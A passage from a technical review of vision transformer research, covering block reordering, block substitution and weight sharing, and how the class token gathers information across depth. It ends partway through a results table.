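The full-shuffle result gives only a loose estimate of the effect of shuffling just the middle blocks. One order in 132 keeps the first and last blocks in place, so only the middle ten are shuffled. If Freiberger and colleagues sampled enough orders to represent these cases fairly, ViT-B/16 averaged at most 132 × 0.13%, or 17%, on them. If all other orders scored 0.1%, the average would be about 4%. At either figure, shuffling the middle ten blocks would also be very harmful. But shuffling ten blocks is a much harsher test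 than shuffling six, so this wouldn't show that the middle of the network can't tolerate small changes of order.

The direct tests would be easy to run. A 12-block model has only 11 pairs of adjacent blocks, and a researcher could compare swapping each pair with deleting either block. The middle six blocks can be arranged in 720 orders, few enough to test them all.

### Training a vision transformer to work in any order

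Freiberger and colleagues mainly wanted to make vision transformers work when blocks run on separate devices that may fail or respond in an unpredictable order. Their method, LayerShuffle, trains an already trained model further, with the blocks in a new random order for every batch. They trained for up to 20 epochs on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-100, with five networks for each setting.

They also tried two variants. With position encoding, each block learns a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 12 positions it can occupy. The network attaches the vector for the current position to every token, and an extra layer maps the result back to the usual length. With position prediction, a small classifier on each block's output learns to identify the block's current position. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

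| Model and dataset | Order in the test | Baseline | LayerShuffle | With position encoding | With position prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Original | 82.61 | 75.22 | 75.28 | 74.41 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Random | 0.13 | 62.77 | 63.61 | 61.18 |
| DeiT-Base, ImageNet | Original | 81.16 | 76.57 | 76.18 | 75.08 |
| DeiT-Base, ImageNet | Random | 0.12 | 66.62 | 65.89 | 64.51 |
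| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Original | 89.62 | 64.43 | 61.98 | 60.88 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Random | 0.64 | 54.34 | 55.47 | 53.53 |
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-100 | Original | 87.31 | 75.04 | 72.13 | 66.94 |
| DeiT-Base, CIFAR-100 | Random | 0.53 | 64.99 | 64.31 | 58.77 |

The vision transformer's architecture therefore allows the blocks to run in any order. The networks also cannot have memorised the orders, because nearly every order in the test was new to them. At the smaller of the two batch sizes that Freiberger and colleagues used, 20 epochs of training on ImageNet include about 200,000 orders, less than 0.05% of all possible orders.

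Gaining this flexibility reduced ImageNet accuracy in the original order by 7.4 points for ViT-B/16 and 4.6 for DeiT-Base. Both still did 10 to 12 points better in the original order than in a random one, although training is very unlikely to have ever included the original order. Freiberger and colleagues think this is most likely because they started from models trained in the normal order.

Learning one new fixed order seems to be easier than handling every order with the same weights, as a LayerShuffle model must. Zhao and colleagues trained shuffled versions of BERT-Base for three more epochs, each in its own order. When at least five blocks had stayed in their original positions, some versions matched or beat the original score. Even when fewer had, the models recovered much of the lost accuracy in fewer than 2,000 weight updates.

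With the blocks in random order, position encoding made ViT-B/16 slightly better and DeiT-Base slightly worse. Freiberger and colleagues infer that blocks can already get their position from their input. The position classifiers' 99.99% accuracy does not establish this, because training also adjusted the blocks to make the classifiers succeed. The blocks could have learned to mark the vectors with a running count. The accuracy does show that the network can carry information about position. Fitting the same kind of classifier to a finished LayerShuffle model, with its blocks frozen, would test whether the network does so without this extra training.

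### Missing blocks in a reordered network

Freiberger and colleagues then ran ViT-B/16 with only 3, 6 or 9 of its 12 blocks, comparing LayerShuffle with LayerDrop, which skips random blocks during training. In the original order, both models scored between 70% and 80% with nine blocks, with LayerDrop slightly higher. The two models did about equally well with six. With three blocks, the LayerShuffle model scored about 18% and the LayerDrop model scored close to zero.

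When the remaining blocks ran in random order, only the LayerShuffle model worked. The LayerDrop model did poorly however many blocks remained, so training with missing blocks evidently did not prepare it for a full change of order. LayerShuffle training removed no blocks, yet the model tolerated deletions almost as well as one trained for them.

Separately trained models of three and six blocks did much better in their original order than either method did at those sizes. The three-block model also had a surprisingly high average in random order. Three blocks have only six possible orders, and Freiberger and colleagues suspect that the original one was among the five they tried. The chance of drawing it at least once in five attempts is 60%.

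### What a block adds in different positions

Freiberger and colleagues measured the length of the update that each block adds to the class token, to find out how the trained networks still work when their blocks are reordered. They passed 1,000 ImageNet images through the original ViT-B/16 and a LayerShuffle model, changing the order of the blocks for every image.

In the original model, the lengths of the blocks' updates varied widely and did not clearly depend on a block's position. After LayerShuffle training, blocks originally near the start of the network often added longer updates when they ran early, and blocks originally near the end often did so when they ran late. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a block learns during training to contribute when its input resembles what it originally received and to add little otherwise.

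If this is right, LayerShuffle makes misplaced blocks act partly as if they had been deleted. That would help explain why the same training improves tolerance of missing blocks. It would also suggest that ordinary models fail because their misplaced blocks keep adding large updates that later blocks can't use.

However, the length of an update is an imperfect measure of its contribution. Freiberger and colleagues say that the original model's blocks contribute evenly to its prediction wherever they run, but when the blocks run in random order, that prediction is no better than a guess, so long updates may then be harmful or irrelevant. The measurement also leaves out the patch tokens, which can affect the class token through later attention layers. Shrinking the updates of misplaced blocks in an ordinary model, without training it, would test the explanation more directly.

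A second analysis used UMAP, which plots long vectors as points on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. The outputs of one block in the LayerShuffle model formed overlapping regions according to the block's position, with those from the earliest positions apart from the rest. The original model showed only rough trends. A block in the LayerShuffle model therefore produces different vectors depending on its position, and processing near the input seems to differ most from the rest.

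### Vision transformers trained with blocks in parallel

In *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2022) removed the order between neighbouring blocks before training. They paired the blocks, gave both attention layers in a pair the same input, and added both outputs to the residual path. They then did the same with the two MLP layers. Unlike Sun and colleagues, who averaged the outputs of parallel blocks, they did not scale the outputs down.

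They justify this with an approximation. If r and r′ are the updates of two neighbouring layers and r is small enough, then

r′(x + r(x)) ≈ r′(x)

so the second layer computes almost the same update whether or not the first has run. If the approximation also holds with r and r′ exchanged, both orders give about x + r(x) + r′(x), and a swap makes little difference. Touvron and colleagues expect it to improve with depth because each layer then makes up a smaller part of the whole computation.

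"Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers" compares a ViT-Base with 36 blocks in sequence to one with 18 parallel pairs. After 400 epochs of training, both reached 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet. With LayerScale, a method that multiplies each block's update by learned factors, both reached 84.1%. Pairs worked better than groups of three or four in nearly all the paper's tests with 36 or 60 blocks. With 24 blocks, the two narrowest models did better with their blocks in sequence.

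Touvron and colleagues trained every arrangement separately, so the weights could adapt to it. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a trained vision transformer tolerates reordering. They show that a deep vision transformer can work without any order inside its pairs of blocks. The parallel design removes the order of only 18 of the 630 possible pairs among 36 blocks, or about 3%. This result supports the idea that neighbouring blocks need not depend much on each other, but a model trained with its blocks in sequence may still have learned to use their order.

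## Replacing one vision transformer block with another

Neighbouring blocks that depend little on each other may still perform different computations. Substitution tests this by running a copy of one block in place of another.

### Similar vectors, different work

Suppose an image enters a two-block network as the vector (10, 0). Block 1 adds 1 to the second component and block 2 subtracts 1 from it. The readout predicts class B if the second component is above 1.5, class C if it is below −1.5, and class A otherwise.

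| Blocks that run | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 (normal) | (10, 0) | A |
| Only 1 | (10, 1) | A |
| Only 2 | (10, −1) | A |
| 2, then 1 | (10, 0) | A |
| 1 twice | (10, 2) | B |
| 2 twice | (10, −2) | C |

In the normal run, the vectors after the two blocks are (10, 1) and (10, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. They are similar only because the residual connection carries the same 10 past both blocks. The network's prediction stays the same if either block is removed or if the two are swapped. But neither block can replace the other, because their updates point in opposite directions.

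More generally, a copy of block i in the place of block j replaces the update fⱼ with fᵢ. If both updates would have length u for the same input and the angle between them is θ, the immediate error is

‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖ = u √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Deleting block j causes an error of u, the update that the block would have added. If another block's update is the same size, replacing block j with a copy of that block causes a smaller error than deletion only when the two updates are less than 60 degrees apart. At right angles, the copy's error is 1.41 times the deletion's. Lad and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in the second half of two language models have nearly orthogonal outputs, so copying a block there should do more harm than deleting one, unless later blocks correct the error.

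The formula also shows that if u is small, the copy does little damage whatever the angle, so a harmless substitution can be misleading. Deleting a block must clearly hurt performance before a successful copy suggests that the two blocks do the same work.

### Phases in the similarity matrices

Jacobs and colleagues looked for groups of related blocks in vision transformers that differed in size and training method. For every pair of blocks, they measured the cosine similarity between the same token's vectors after the two blocks. In each model, the resulting matrix showed a few phases, which are runs of consecutive blocks with high similarity within a run and lower similarity between runs.

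To place the boundaries, they fix the number of phases, k, and search for the division with the highest total score. A phase of n blocks, from i to j, scores the average similarity S over all pairs of its blocks, including each block paired with itself:

g(i, j) = (1 / n²) Σₚ Σᵣ S(p, r), with p and r running from i to j

In an example with four blocks, blocks 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, blocks 3 and 4 also have 0.9, and every other pair has 0.5. Dividing them into 1–2 and 3–4 gives 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90. Splitting off block 1 alone gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the search selects the even division.

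In the 12-block DINOv2-Base, the search puts the boundaries after block 7 for two phases, after blocks 7 and 10 for three, and after blocks 4, 7 and 10 for four. It returns k phases for any matrix, even one in which similarity declines smoothly with distance. It therefore finds the best boundaries for a given k but doesn't show that the network has distinct phases.

Jacobs and colleagues recognise that similar vectors do not guarantee similar computation. They propose the block-recurrent hypothesis, which holds that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the computation of all L blocks in a trained vision transformer. If Bⱼ is a shared block that runs nⱼ times, the hypothesis requires

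E ‖yₗ − Bₖ⁽ⁿᵏ⁾( … B₁⁽ⁿ¹⁾(y₀))‖ ≤ ε

at every depth l, where the numbers of runs add up to l and E is the average over images. The total amount of computation must also stay the same. Matching the vectors at every depth rules out a substitute network that does all the work in one step and idles in the others.

The definition sets no value for ε, so a network can satisfy the hypothesis more or less closely. It also requires only that suitable shared blocks exist, not that any of them be one of the network's own blocks.

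### Training Raptor to imitate DINOv2

To find such shared blocks, Jacobs and colleagues trained a surrogate model called Raptor on the internal vectors of DINOv2-Base. Each shared block has the same design as a DINOv2 block. In the three-block version, the first block runs seven times, the second three times and the third twice, following the phase boundaries.

The training combines two methods. With teacher forcing, a shared block receives DINOv2's true vectors at one depth and learns to predict those at the next. With autoregressive training, it receives its own previous prediction, as it will in use, so it must learn to predict from inputs that contain its accumulated errors. Jacobs and colleagues first train each shared block separately for 20 epochs. Teacher forcing makes up half the loss at the start and fades to zero over the first five epochs. They then connect the blocks and train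 the whole sequence autoregressively for another 20 epochs.

Adding the parts of the method one at a time gave these ImageNet accuracies for three shared blocks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 3.9% |
| Autoregressive training added | 72.7% |
| Learned scaling factors for each depth added | 75.2% |
| Extra weight on errors in the class token added | 76.7% |
| Joint training of all three blocks added | 82.4% |
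| Readout retrained | 83.0% |

The first row shows that a block trained to imitate each step from correct inputs can still fail completely when it runs on its own outputs. So even if two trained blocks gave similar updates for normal inputs, one might not be able to replace the other in a running network.

Because of the scaling factors, a shared block does not compute exactly the same function at every step. But the factors added only 2.5 points to Raptor's accuracy, so most of that accuracy does not depend on them.

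Jacobs and colleagues then compared Raptor with two sizes of DINOv2 on three tasks, training linear readouts on the frozen networks. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the last column gives the error in estimating distances from the camera.

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
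| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With two shared blocks, Raptor keeps 96% of DINOv2-Base's ImageNet accuracy, and with three it keeps 98%. On segmentation, where the readout uses only patch tokens, it keeps 83% of the score with two blocks and 91% with three. On both segmentation and distance, Raptor does worse than DINOv2-Small, which has narrower blocks, even with four shared blocks. ImageNet accuracy therefore overstates how much Raptor preserves.

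Raptor's internal vectors also match DINOv2's only loosely in places. Jacobs and colleagues describe the cosine similarity between the two as mostly above 0.7, but a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

To test whether the phase boundaries matter, researchers trained surrogates of a ViT-Base that had 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Surrogates that used the boundaries from the search often beat the average for random divisions by more than one standard deviation. If the random scores followed a bell curve, about one in six random divisions would also beat the average by that much, so the advantage is fairly modest.

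An untrained vision transformer was easier to imitate than a trained one, so some of Raptor's success must come from the architecture alone. But the imitation got worse once a network began to overfit its training images, and it improved when the network had been trained with stochastic depth.

### Copying frozen blocks in DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues also tested substitution without training a surrogate. They replaced one, two or three blocks of DINOv2-Base with other blocks from the same network and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. Replacing blocks with others from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using blocks from a different phase made the model collapse.

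Jacobs and colleagues' graph caption describes layers "replaced with another layer", so the test appears to copy one block over another rather than swap the two. They plot the accuracies without stating the values, and describe the size of the effect only with the words "preserved" and "collapse".

The paper concludes that blocks within a phase are functionally interchangeable. The evidence for this would be stronger if deleting the same blocks substantially harmed performance. If single blocks of DINOv2-Base are as dispensable as those of DINOv2-Giant, replacing a DINOv2-Base block with a copy of another from the same phase could be harmless simply because both blocks make small updates.

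Distance is another possible explanation, since blocks in the same phase are also closer together. When DINOv2-Base is divided into two phases, blocks in the same phase are 2.5 places apart on average, and blocks in different phases are 6 places apart. With three phases, the averages are 2.4 and 5.5. The same contrast would appear without any sharp boundary if damage grew steadily with distance. Copying block 7 into position 8 and copying block 6 into position 7 both move a block one place, but only the first crosses the main boundary. Comparing many such pairs would show whether the boundary itself matters.

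The direction of copying may also matter. Jacobs and colleagues found that token vectors grow longer with depth in DINOv2. A block normalises its input before computing, so the length of its update should depend little on where it runs. If late blocks make longer updates, a late block copied to an early position would add an update that is too large for the shorter vectors there, while an early block copied to a late position would add relatively little. Copies of late blocks could then cause most of the damage from copying between phases.

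If DINOv2-Base tolerates single deletions as well as the models that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, the collapse across phases means that replacing a block with one from the wrong phase does more harm than deleting it. In that case, the blocks of a vision transformer are not all interchangeable, even though the network can do without many of them.

### Copies of the centre block in language models

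Repeating the centre block harmed Llama2-7B and BERT-Large more than any other change Sun and colleagues made, and much more than skipping the middle blocks. Performance quickly fell towards chance as copies replaced more blocks.

The middle blocks of Llama2-7B are a real case of the two-block example. Their functions are not interchangeable, although they had looked like good candidates for replacement because their vectors are similar and the model tolerates the loss of several of them.

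To find out why the copies did so badly, Sun and colleagues compared the internal vectors of Llama2-7B under both treatments. Skipping five central blocks largely preserved the intact model's pattern of similarity between vectors at different depths. Replacing those blocks with copies of the centre block made the vectors drift apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two blocks. Sun and colleagues conclude that repetition pushes the vectors out of the representation space that the middle blocks share.

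A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose m middle blocks make updates of length u, all at right angles to each other, and the centre block makes the same update every time it runs. Skipping all m blocks causes an error of

u √m

Running the centre block m times leaves out the other m − 1 updates and adds m − 1 unwanted copies of its own, so the error is

u √((m − 1) + (m − 1)²) = u √(m(m − 1))

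Repetition therefore causes √(m − 1) times the error of skipping, which is twice the error for 5 blocks and four times for 17. Real blocks respond to changes in their input, so their updates will not stay constant, but any tendency to repeat an update adds up in the same way. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a similar effect, runaway growth, when they repeated a ResNet's last block.

Jacobs and colleagues replaced at most three blocks in DINOv2, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced up to nearly all of a language model's blocks with copies of a single block. Drift should be worst with that many copies, so the contrast is not good evidence that vision transformers tolerate copies better than language models do. A fair test would fill the middle of a vision transformer with copies of its centre block and compare the loss with that from skipping the same positions.

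### Why a trained block can succeed where a copy fails

In the two-block example, neither block can replace the other, but a single new block can replace both. The new block adds 1 − 2s to the second component, where s is that component's current value. Its first run turns (10, 0) into (10, 1), and its second run turns (10, 1) back into (10, 0). It reproduces both original updates exactly because the amount it adds depends on its input.

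Raptor trains a shared block to stand in for the original ones. Replacing a block with a frozen copy of another is a stricter test, because it works only if an existing block already does the other's job. Raptor's 96% is therefore not evidence that DINOv2's own blocks are interchangeable. The failure of copied blocks in Llama2-7B also does not rule out a good surrogate for that model, since training might find a shared block unlike any of the originals.

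Raptor's success is nontrivial because one shared block, the size of a single DINOv2 block, has to reproduce the computation of seven. The small loss of accuracy on ImageNet suggests that the seven original blocks use far more weights than their combined computation needs.

### One block for the whole network

Two groups have trained vision transformers that apply a single block at every depth, the most extreme form of weight sharing. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with ordinary ones trained in the same way. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a different training recipe and also tests a version in which the MLP layer changes with depth. In both studies, the single-block models apply their block as many times as the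 ordinary models have blocks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Size | Ordinary, Byra and colleagues | One block, same study | Ordinary, Bulat and colleagues | One block, same study | One block with a changing MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (width 384) | 78.2 | 68.1 | 79.9 | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| Base (width 768) | 78.9 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 76.4 | 83.0 |
| Large (width 1,024) | 80.8 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.8 |

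For the Base model, Byra and colleagues cut parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million and lost only one percentage point. Computation stayed the same, since the block still runs 12 times. They conclude that a wide enough block can recover most of the benefit of separate blocks.

The results of Bulat and colleagues suggest a larger loss. With their recipe, plain sharing lowered performance by 6.4 points at Base size and 5.8 at Large. Their ordinary models were 3 to 4 points better than those of Byra and colleagues at these sizes, while their plain single-block models were slightly worse. Separate blocks may therefore have an advantage that appears only with a suitable training recipe, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

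Both studies found a large loss of accuracy at Small size. Byra and colleagues could not recover it by raising the number of steps from 12 to 18 or by adding attention heads, but widening the vectors steadily reduced the loss. Using more distinct blocks also helped. With 12 steps in total, accuracy was 72.9% with two distinct blocks, 76.4% with four and 78.1% with six, which was almost the same as with twelve. A narrow vision transformer apparently needs several different blocks, but about half the usual number may be enough.

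For a fixed number of parameters, a single wide block performed better than several narrow ones. A wide block with about 8.6 million parameters reached 77.9%, while a model of roughly the same size with 12 separate narrow blocks reached 74.7%. However, the wide model needs more computation.

Bulat and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by storing several MLP layers and mixing their weights. A small network sets the proportions of the mixture based on the current depth, so the model still runs only one MLP layer per step. All depths share the same attention layer. With four stored MLP layers, the Base model matched its ordinary counterpart with 73% fewer parameters. Different depths therefore benefit from different MLP weights. It remains unclear whether MLP layers need this variety more than attention layers do without a matching test that varies only the attention layer.

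Bulat and colleagues separately trained a plain single block to reproduce only the final vectors of DINOv2-Base. It reached 79.4% on ImageNet, which is 94% of DINOv2's accuracy, while Raptor with two blocks reached 96%. The training methods differ, but a surrogate can evidently come close to Raptor's accuracy without phases. High final accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the phases, and the match at intermediate depths is stronger evidence.

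The single-block models also show that the same weights can function differently at different depths. Byra and colleagues divided each weight matrix of their trained Base model into independent directions and estimated how much each one mattered at each step. They then removed 60% of the directions from the matrix that computes the value vectors in attention, without retraining. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose the directions separately for each step, but about 23% when they removed the same ones at every step. Accuracy also fell when they applied each step's selection to a different step. The block receives no signal about its current step, so these differences must come from the vectors that enter it.

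Bulat and colleagues tested the role of depth in their mixed model by changing which stored MLP layer received which mixing proportion, while keeping the layers and proportions themselves the same. With four stored layers, all 23 possible reassignments made the final vectors less similar to DINOv2's. This is only mild evidence that each MLP layer has become specialised for certain depths, because almost any change to trained weights might also reduce the similarity.

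## What the class token does at each depth

The similarity matrices that suggest phases in vision transformers average over all tokens, so they almost entirely reflect the patch tokens. The class token changes at different depths from the patch tokens, and in many models the readout uses only the class token.

### Patch tokens settle while the class token still turns

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared the vectors after every pair of blocks in ViT-Large. When they included all tokens, a large group of later blocks had highly correlated vectors, which means that the patch tokens changed little there. The class token changed slowly in the early blocks and quickly in the later ones. They infer that the later blocks do little to individual patches and mainly gather information into the class token.

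Jacobs and colleagues found a similar contrast in DINOv2. For each token, they measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block. The class token changed direction most near the end of the network and settled into its final direction only in the last phase. Patch tokens approached theirs earlier and more smoothly. The angles also changed abruptly at the phase boundaries, but this adds only weak evidence for the phases, because the boundaries and the angles both come from cosine similarities.

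A vector can change direction without gaining any information about the class. Researchers measure that information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors at one depth. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In the middle blocks, probes on the class token predicted the ImageNet class less well than probes on an average of ordinary patch tokens. The class token gave better predictions only in the last blocks.

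*Lab Note*, a January 2026 blog post that was not peer reviewed, reports that class information builds up gradually in the class tokens of five models. Applying ViT-Base's own readout to the class token at layer 5 gave only about 10% accuracy, but the correct class ranked on average in the top 5% of the 1,000 classes. The class token therefore holds a good deal of information well before its sharp late turns.

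These measurements all come from intact networks. They show what information the class token contains at a given depth, but not whether later blocks use it. Testing that requires an intervention.

### Blocking attention between patches

Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed attention between patch tokens in some blocks of a frozen ViT-Base pre-trained on JFT-300M, but kept attention between the patches and the class token. Removing patch-to-patch attention from the last few blocks had relatively little effect on accuracy, whereas removing it from the first few lowered accuracy considerably.

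Part of this result follows from the architecture. The readout does not use the patch tokens, so blocking attention between them in the last block does no harm. Blocking it in the last three blocks can therefore have an effect in only two of them. The architecture does not explain the damage from blocking it in the first few blocks. That damage fits the view that patches exchange most of their useful information early and that the class token collects the results later.

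### Keeping the class token out of the first eleven blocks

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tested that view more directly in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, using a frozen ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. They let the patch tokens attend only to each other in blocks 1 to 11, then inserted a class token before block 12. This class token was computed without any patches, so it was the same for every image. In a separate test, they left the network intact but applied its readout to individual patch tokens instead of the class token, without retraining.

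| Condition | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token joins in block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Readout applied to a patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Readout applied to a patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

One block is enough for the class token to gather most of the information needed for classification, with a loss of 5.6 points, or about 0.07 on the damage scale. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the class token captures global information mostly in the last block. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the last block can gather most of this information when earlier blocks have gathered none. In the intact network, earlier blocks may already have gathered much of it.

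The patch-token results suggest that the last block spreads similar information to every token. Individual features in earlier blocks tend to respond to particular regions, such as the gravel around a lizard, but in the last block they respond fairly evenly across the image. Ghiasi and colleagues compare this to the averaging step at the end of a convolutional network.

*Lab Note* tests the effect of giving the class token false information instead of none. The test randomly exchanges the class tokens among 128 images at a chosen depth, then runs the rest of the network. In all five models, accuracy changed only when the exchange took place in the last layers. The residual connection carries the false content forward, so later updates must outweigh it, which is consistent with the sharp late turns in DINOv2.

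Some of the five models are more informative than others. In the version of CLIP used here, the readout averages the patch tokens, so exchanging class tokens made little difference at any depth. DeiT and DINOv2 also used other tokens alongside the class token. With those other tokens switched off, exchanging class tokens in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the exchange removed the information.

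### Patch tokens without the class token

The class token could still matter in earlier blocks by helping the patch tokens. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) examined this in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, using a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches. They applied the readout to every patch token after the last block, and the correct class scored highest for 60.73% of them.

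Preventing the patch tokens from attending to the class token did not change the share, but preventing them from attending to each other reduced it to 0.12%, about chance level. Some of this drop may come from unfamiliar inputs to later blocks, since setting attention weights to zero can also shrink the attention layer's update. But the difference between the two results is large, and it is consistent with the damage from blocking attention between patches in early blocks.

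When Vilas and colleagues also removed all patches that showed the object, the share of background patches that identified the class fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. Background patches therefore seem to get some class information from the object's patches, although the background itself often suggests the class.

### The class token as a relay

*FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the class token a larger role. It records which token each token attends to most in vision transformers that encode images for language models. In the early blocks, patch tokens attend mostly to their neighbours and the class token, while the class token attends to patches all over the image. In the later blocks, both attend mostly to the same few patch tokens, which the paper calls hub tokens.

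From this, Tong and colleagues argue that the class token acts as a relay. They reason that an early patch token has little direct access to distant patches, so the class token must have given it the information that later directs the patch token's attention to them.

The attention maps don't establish this. The token that receives the most attention may supply only a small part of an update. If a patch token gives 5% of its attention to the class token and spreads the rest evenly over 576 patches, each patch gets less than 0.2%. The class token is then the largest single source, but 95% of the attention goes to the patches. Information can also travel across the image in several short steps. If patch tokens attend up to four places away, information can cross a 24 by 24 grid in six blocks.

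Attention is also a poor measure of how much information a token passes on. Tong and colleagues themselves found that some heavily attended tokens had small value vectors, so they added little to the tokens attending to them. In CLIP, Lu and colleagues found that the vectors of two or three patch tokens per image grow very long, that these tokens attract much of the attention, and that their value vectors then become unusually small. If the hub tokens are like this, the attention they receive is weak evidence that the class token has passed on its preferences.

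Interventions provide stronger evidence that patch tokens don't need the class token to relay class information to them. Vilas and colleagues stopped patch tokens from attending to the class token, and the patch tokens still identified the class as often as before. Ghiasi and colleagues removed the relay from eleven of twelve blocks and accuracy fell by 5.6 points, though some of that loss may have come from the class token missing its early updates. The relay also can't replace direct exchange between patches. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues prevented patches from attending to each other in the early blocks, accuracy fell considerably even though the relay was still available.

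Another of their experiments is compatible with the class token relaying information between distant patches. They let patch tokens attend only to patches within a certain distance, but left attention to and from the class token unrestricted. Accuracy declined gradually as the distance shrank. It declined less than when they blocked the same number of random pairs, except in a large model trained only on standard ImageNet. Repeating the test with the class token kept out until the last block would show whether it relayed information.

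The findings therefore conflict over whether patch tokens need the class token to learn about distant parts of the image, at least for class information, but not over whether they attend to it. The class token might also relay information that matters for answering questions about an image but not for naming its main object, and the models also differ.

### Contributions from many depths

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, appear to contradict the idea that the class token gathers its information late. They trained a surrogate for the MLP layers of CLIP, called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates the output m of the last MLP layer as a sum of terms, one from each depth:

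m ≈ m̂ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

The share of the output credited to depth i is

(cᵢ · m̂) / ‖m̂‖²

and the shares add up to 1. For patch tokens, most of the credit went to the layer itself. For the class token, it was spread over many depths, and several early layers scored as high as the last one or higher. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final class token combines information gathered throughout the network.

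They then removed terms from the class token's sum and used the result in place of the last MLP layer's output. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 80.54% with all terms, 74.86% without the highest-scoring term and 80.48% with only the four highest-scoring terms. On COCO, another image dataset, removing the highest-scoring term lowered accuracy only from 43.26% to 42.78%.

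These ablations intervene on the surrogate's terms, which do not exist as separate parts of CLIP. An early term can also seem important because early vectors predict the last layer's output, even if the network does not use them to compute it. Such a correlation is likely because the class token already holds some class information in its early blocks. The sum also covers only the last MLP layer, and the surrogate does not model the attention layers that carry information from the patches to the class token.

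These results mostly do not contradict each other. Information can build up in the class token over many blocks, as the probes and the transcoder suggest, even if the network does not need most of the early build-up, as the interventions suggest.

Another experiment in the same study also suggests that early patch processing matters. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's MLP layers with the surrogate for only some tokens. The intact model with 32-pixel patches scored 80.42% on ImageNet-100. Accuracy was 80.86% when they replaced all twelve layers for the class token, but 68.74% when they did so for the patch tokens. Replacing only blocks 8 to 12 for the patch tokens gave 80.18%. This last test replaced fewer layers, so accumulated errors may explain some of the gap between the two patch-token results.

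### Why the network can lose a late block

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that vision transformers tolerate the loss of almost any single block after the first. This is surprising if the class token changes most in the late blocks, because deleting one of them might then do serious harm.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first component of the class token is the same for every image and the second measures the evidence for the correct class. The token enters the last four blocks as (10, 0), and each of these blocks adds 5 to the second component.

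| After | Class token | Turn in this block |
|---|---|---|
| Block 9 | (10, 5) | 27° |
| Block 10 | (10, 10) | 18° |
| Block 11 | (10, 15) | 11° |
| Block 12 | (10, 20) | 7° |

The four blocks together turn the class token by 63 degrees. But deleting any one of them leaves the token at (10, 15), only 7 degrees from its normal final direction and with three quarters of the evidence. A readout that only has to rank the correct class first would often still succeed. Deleting all four blocks would leave no evidence.

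The example assumes that each block adds the same update whatever the others do. In a real network, later blocks can also make up for a missing one. If block 10 is gone, block 11 can still attend to the patch tokens, which change so little in the late blocks that most of the information should still be there. The late class-token insertion and the exchange of class tokens between images both support this, because the remaining blocks largely restored the information the class token had lost.

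Recovery cannot explain why the last block can be removed, since no block follows it. The class token must already hold enough evidence after block 11. In the altered network of Ghiasi and colleagues, the token holds none at that point, so deleting block 12 would reduce accuracy to chance. Gathering information late is enough for a fairly accurate prediction, but the unaltered network can lose its last block only because it also gathers information earlier.

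Jacobs and colleagues provide indirect evidence that recovery weakens towards the end of the network. They added a small disturbance to DINOv2's vectors at different depths and measured how far the final vectors moved. Later blocks damped disturbances to the patch tokens, but disturbances to the class token had a larger effect when they came late. The evidence is indirect because deleting a block is a much larger and less random change than these disturbances.

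No deletion test here has measured shared evidence or recovery, and both may contribute to the network's tolerance of deletion. Deleting a late block and recording the class-token updates of the blocks after it could separate the two. If those updates stay the same, the remaining evidence alone explains the tolerance, but if they grow to replace what is missing, the later blocks are compensating. Letting the class token join at block 9, 10 or 11 and then deleting each remaining block would also show how much redundancy the network needs.

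### Separate weights and late class tokens

The class token changes slowly in the early blocks but may interfere most with the patch tokens there. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the normalisation before attention makes the class token's vector much less similar to the patch tokens' vectors, most strongly near the start and the end of the network. They then trained versions of a 24-block DINOv2 model with separate weights for the two kinds of token.

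| Parts with separate weights | ImageNet accuracy | Average segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 64.5 |
| Normalisation in all blocks | 85.1% | 65.6 |
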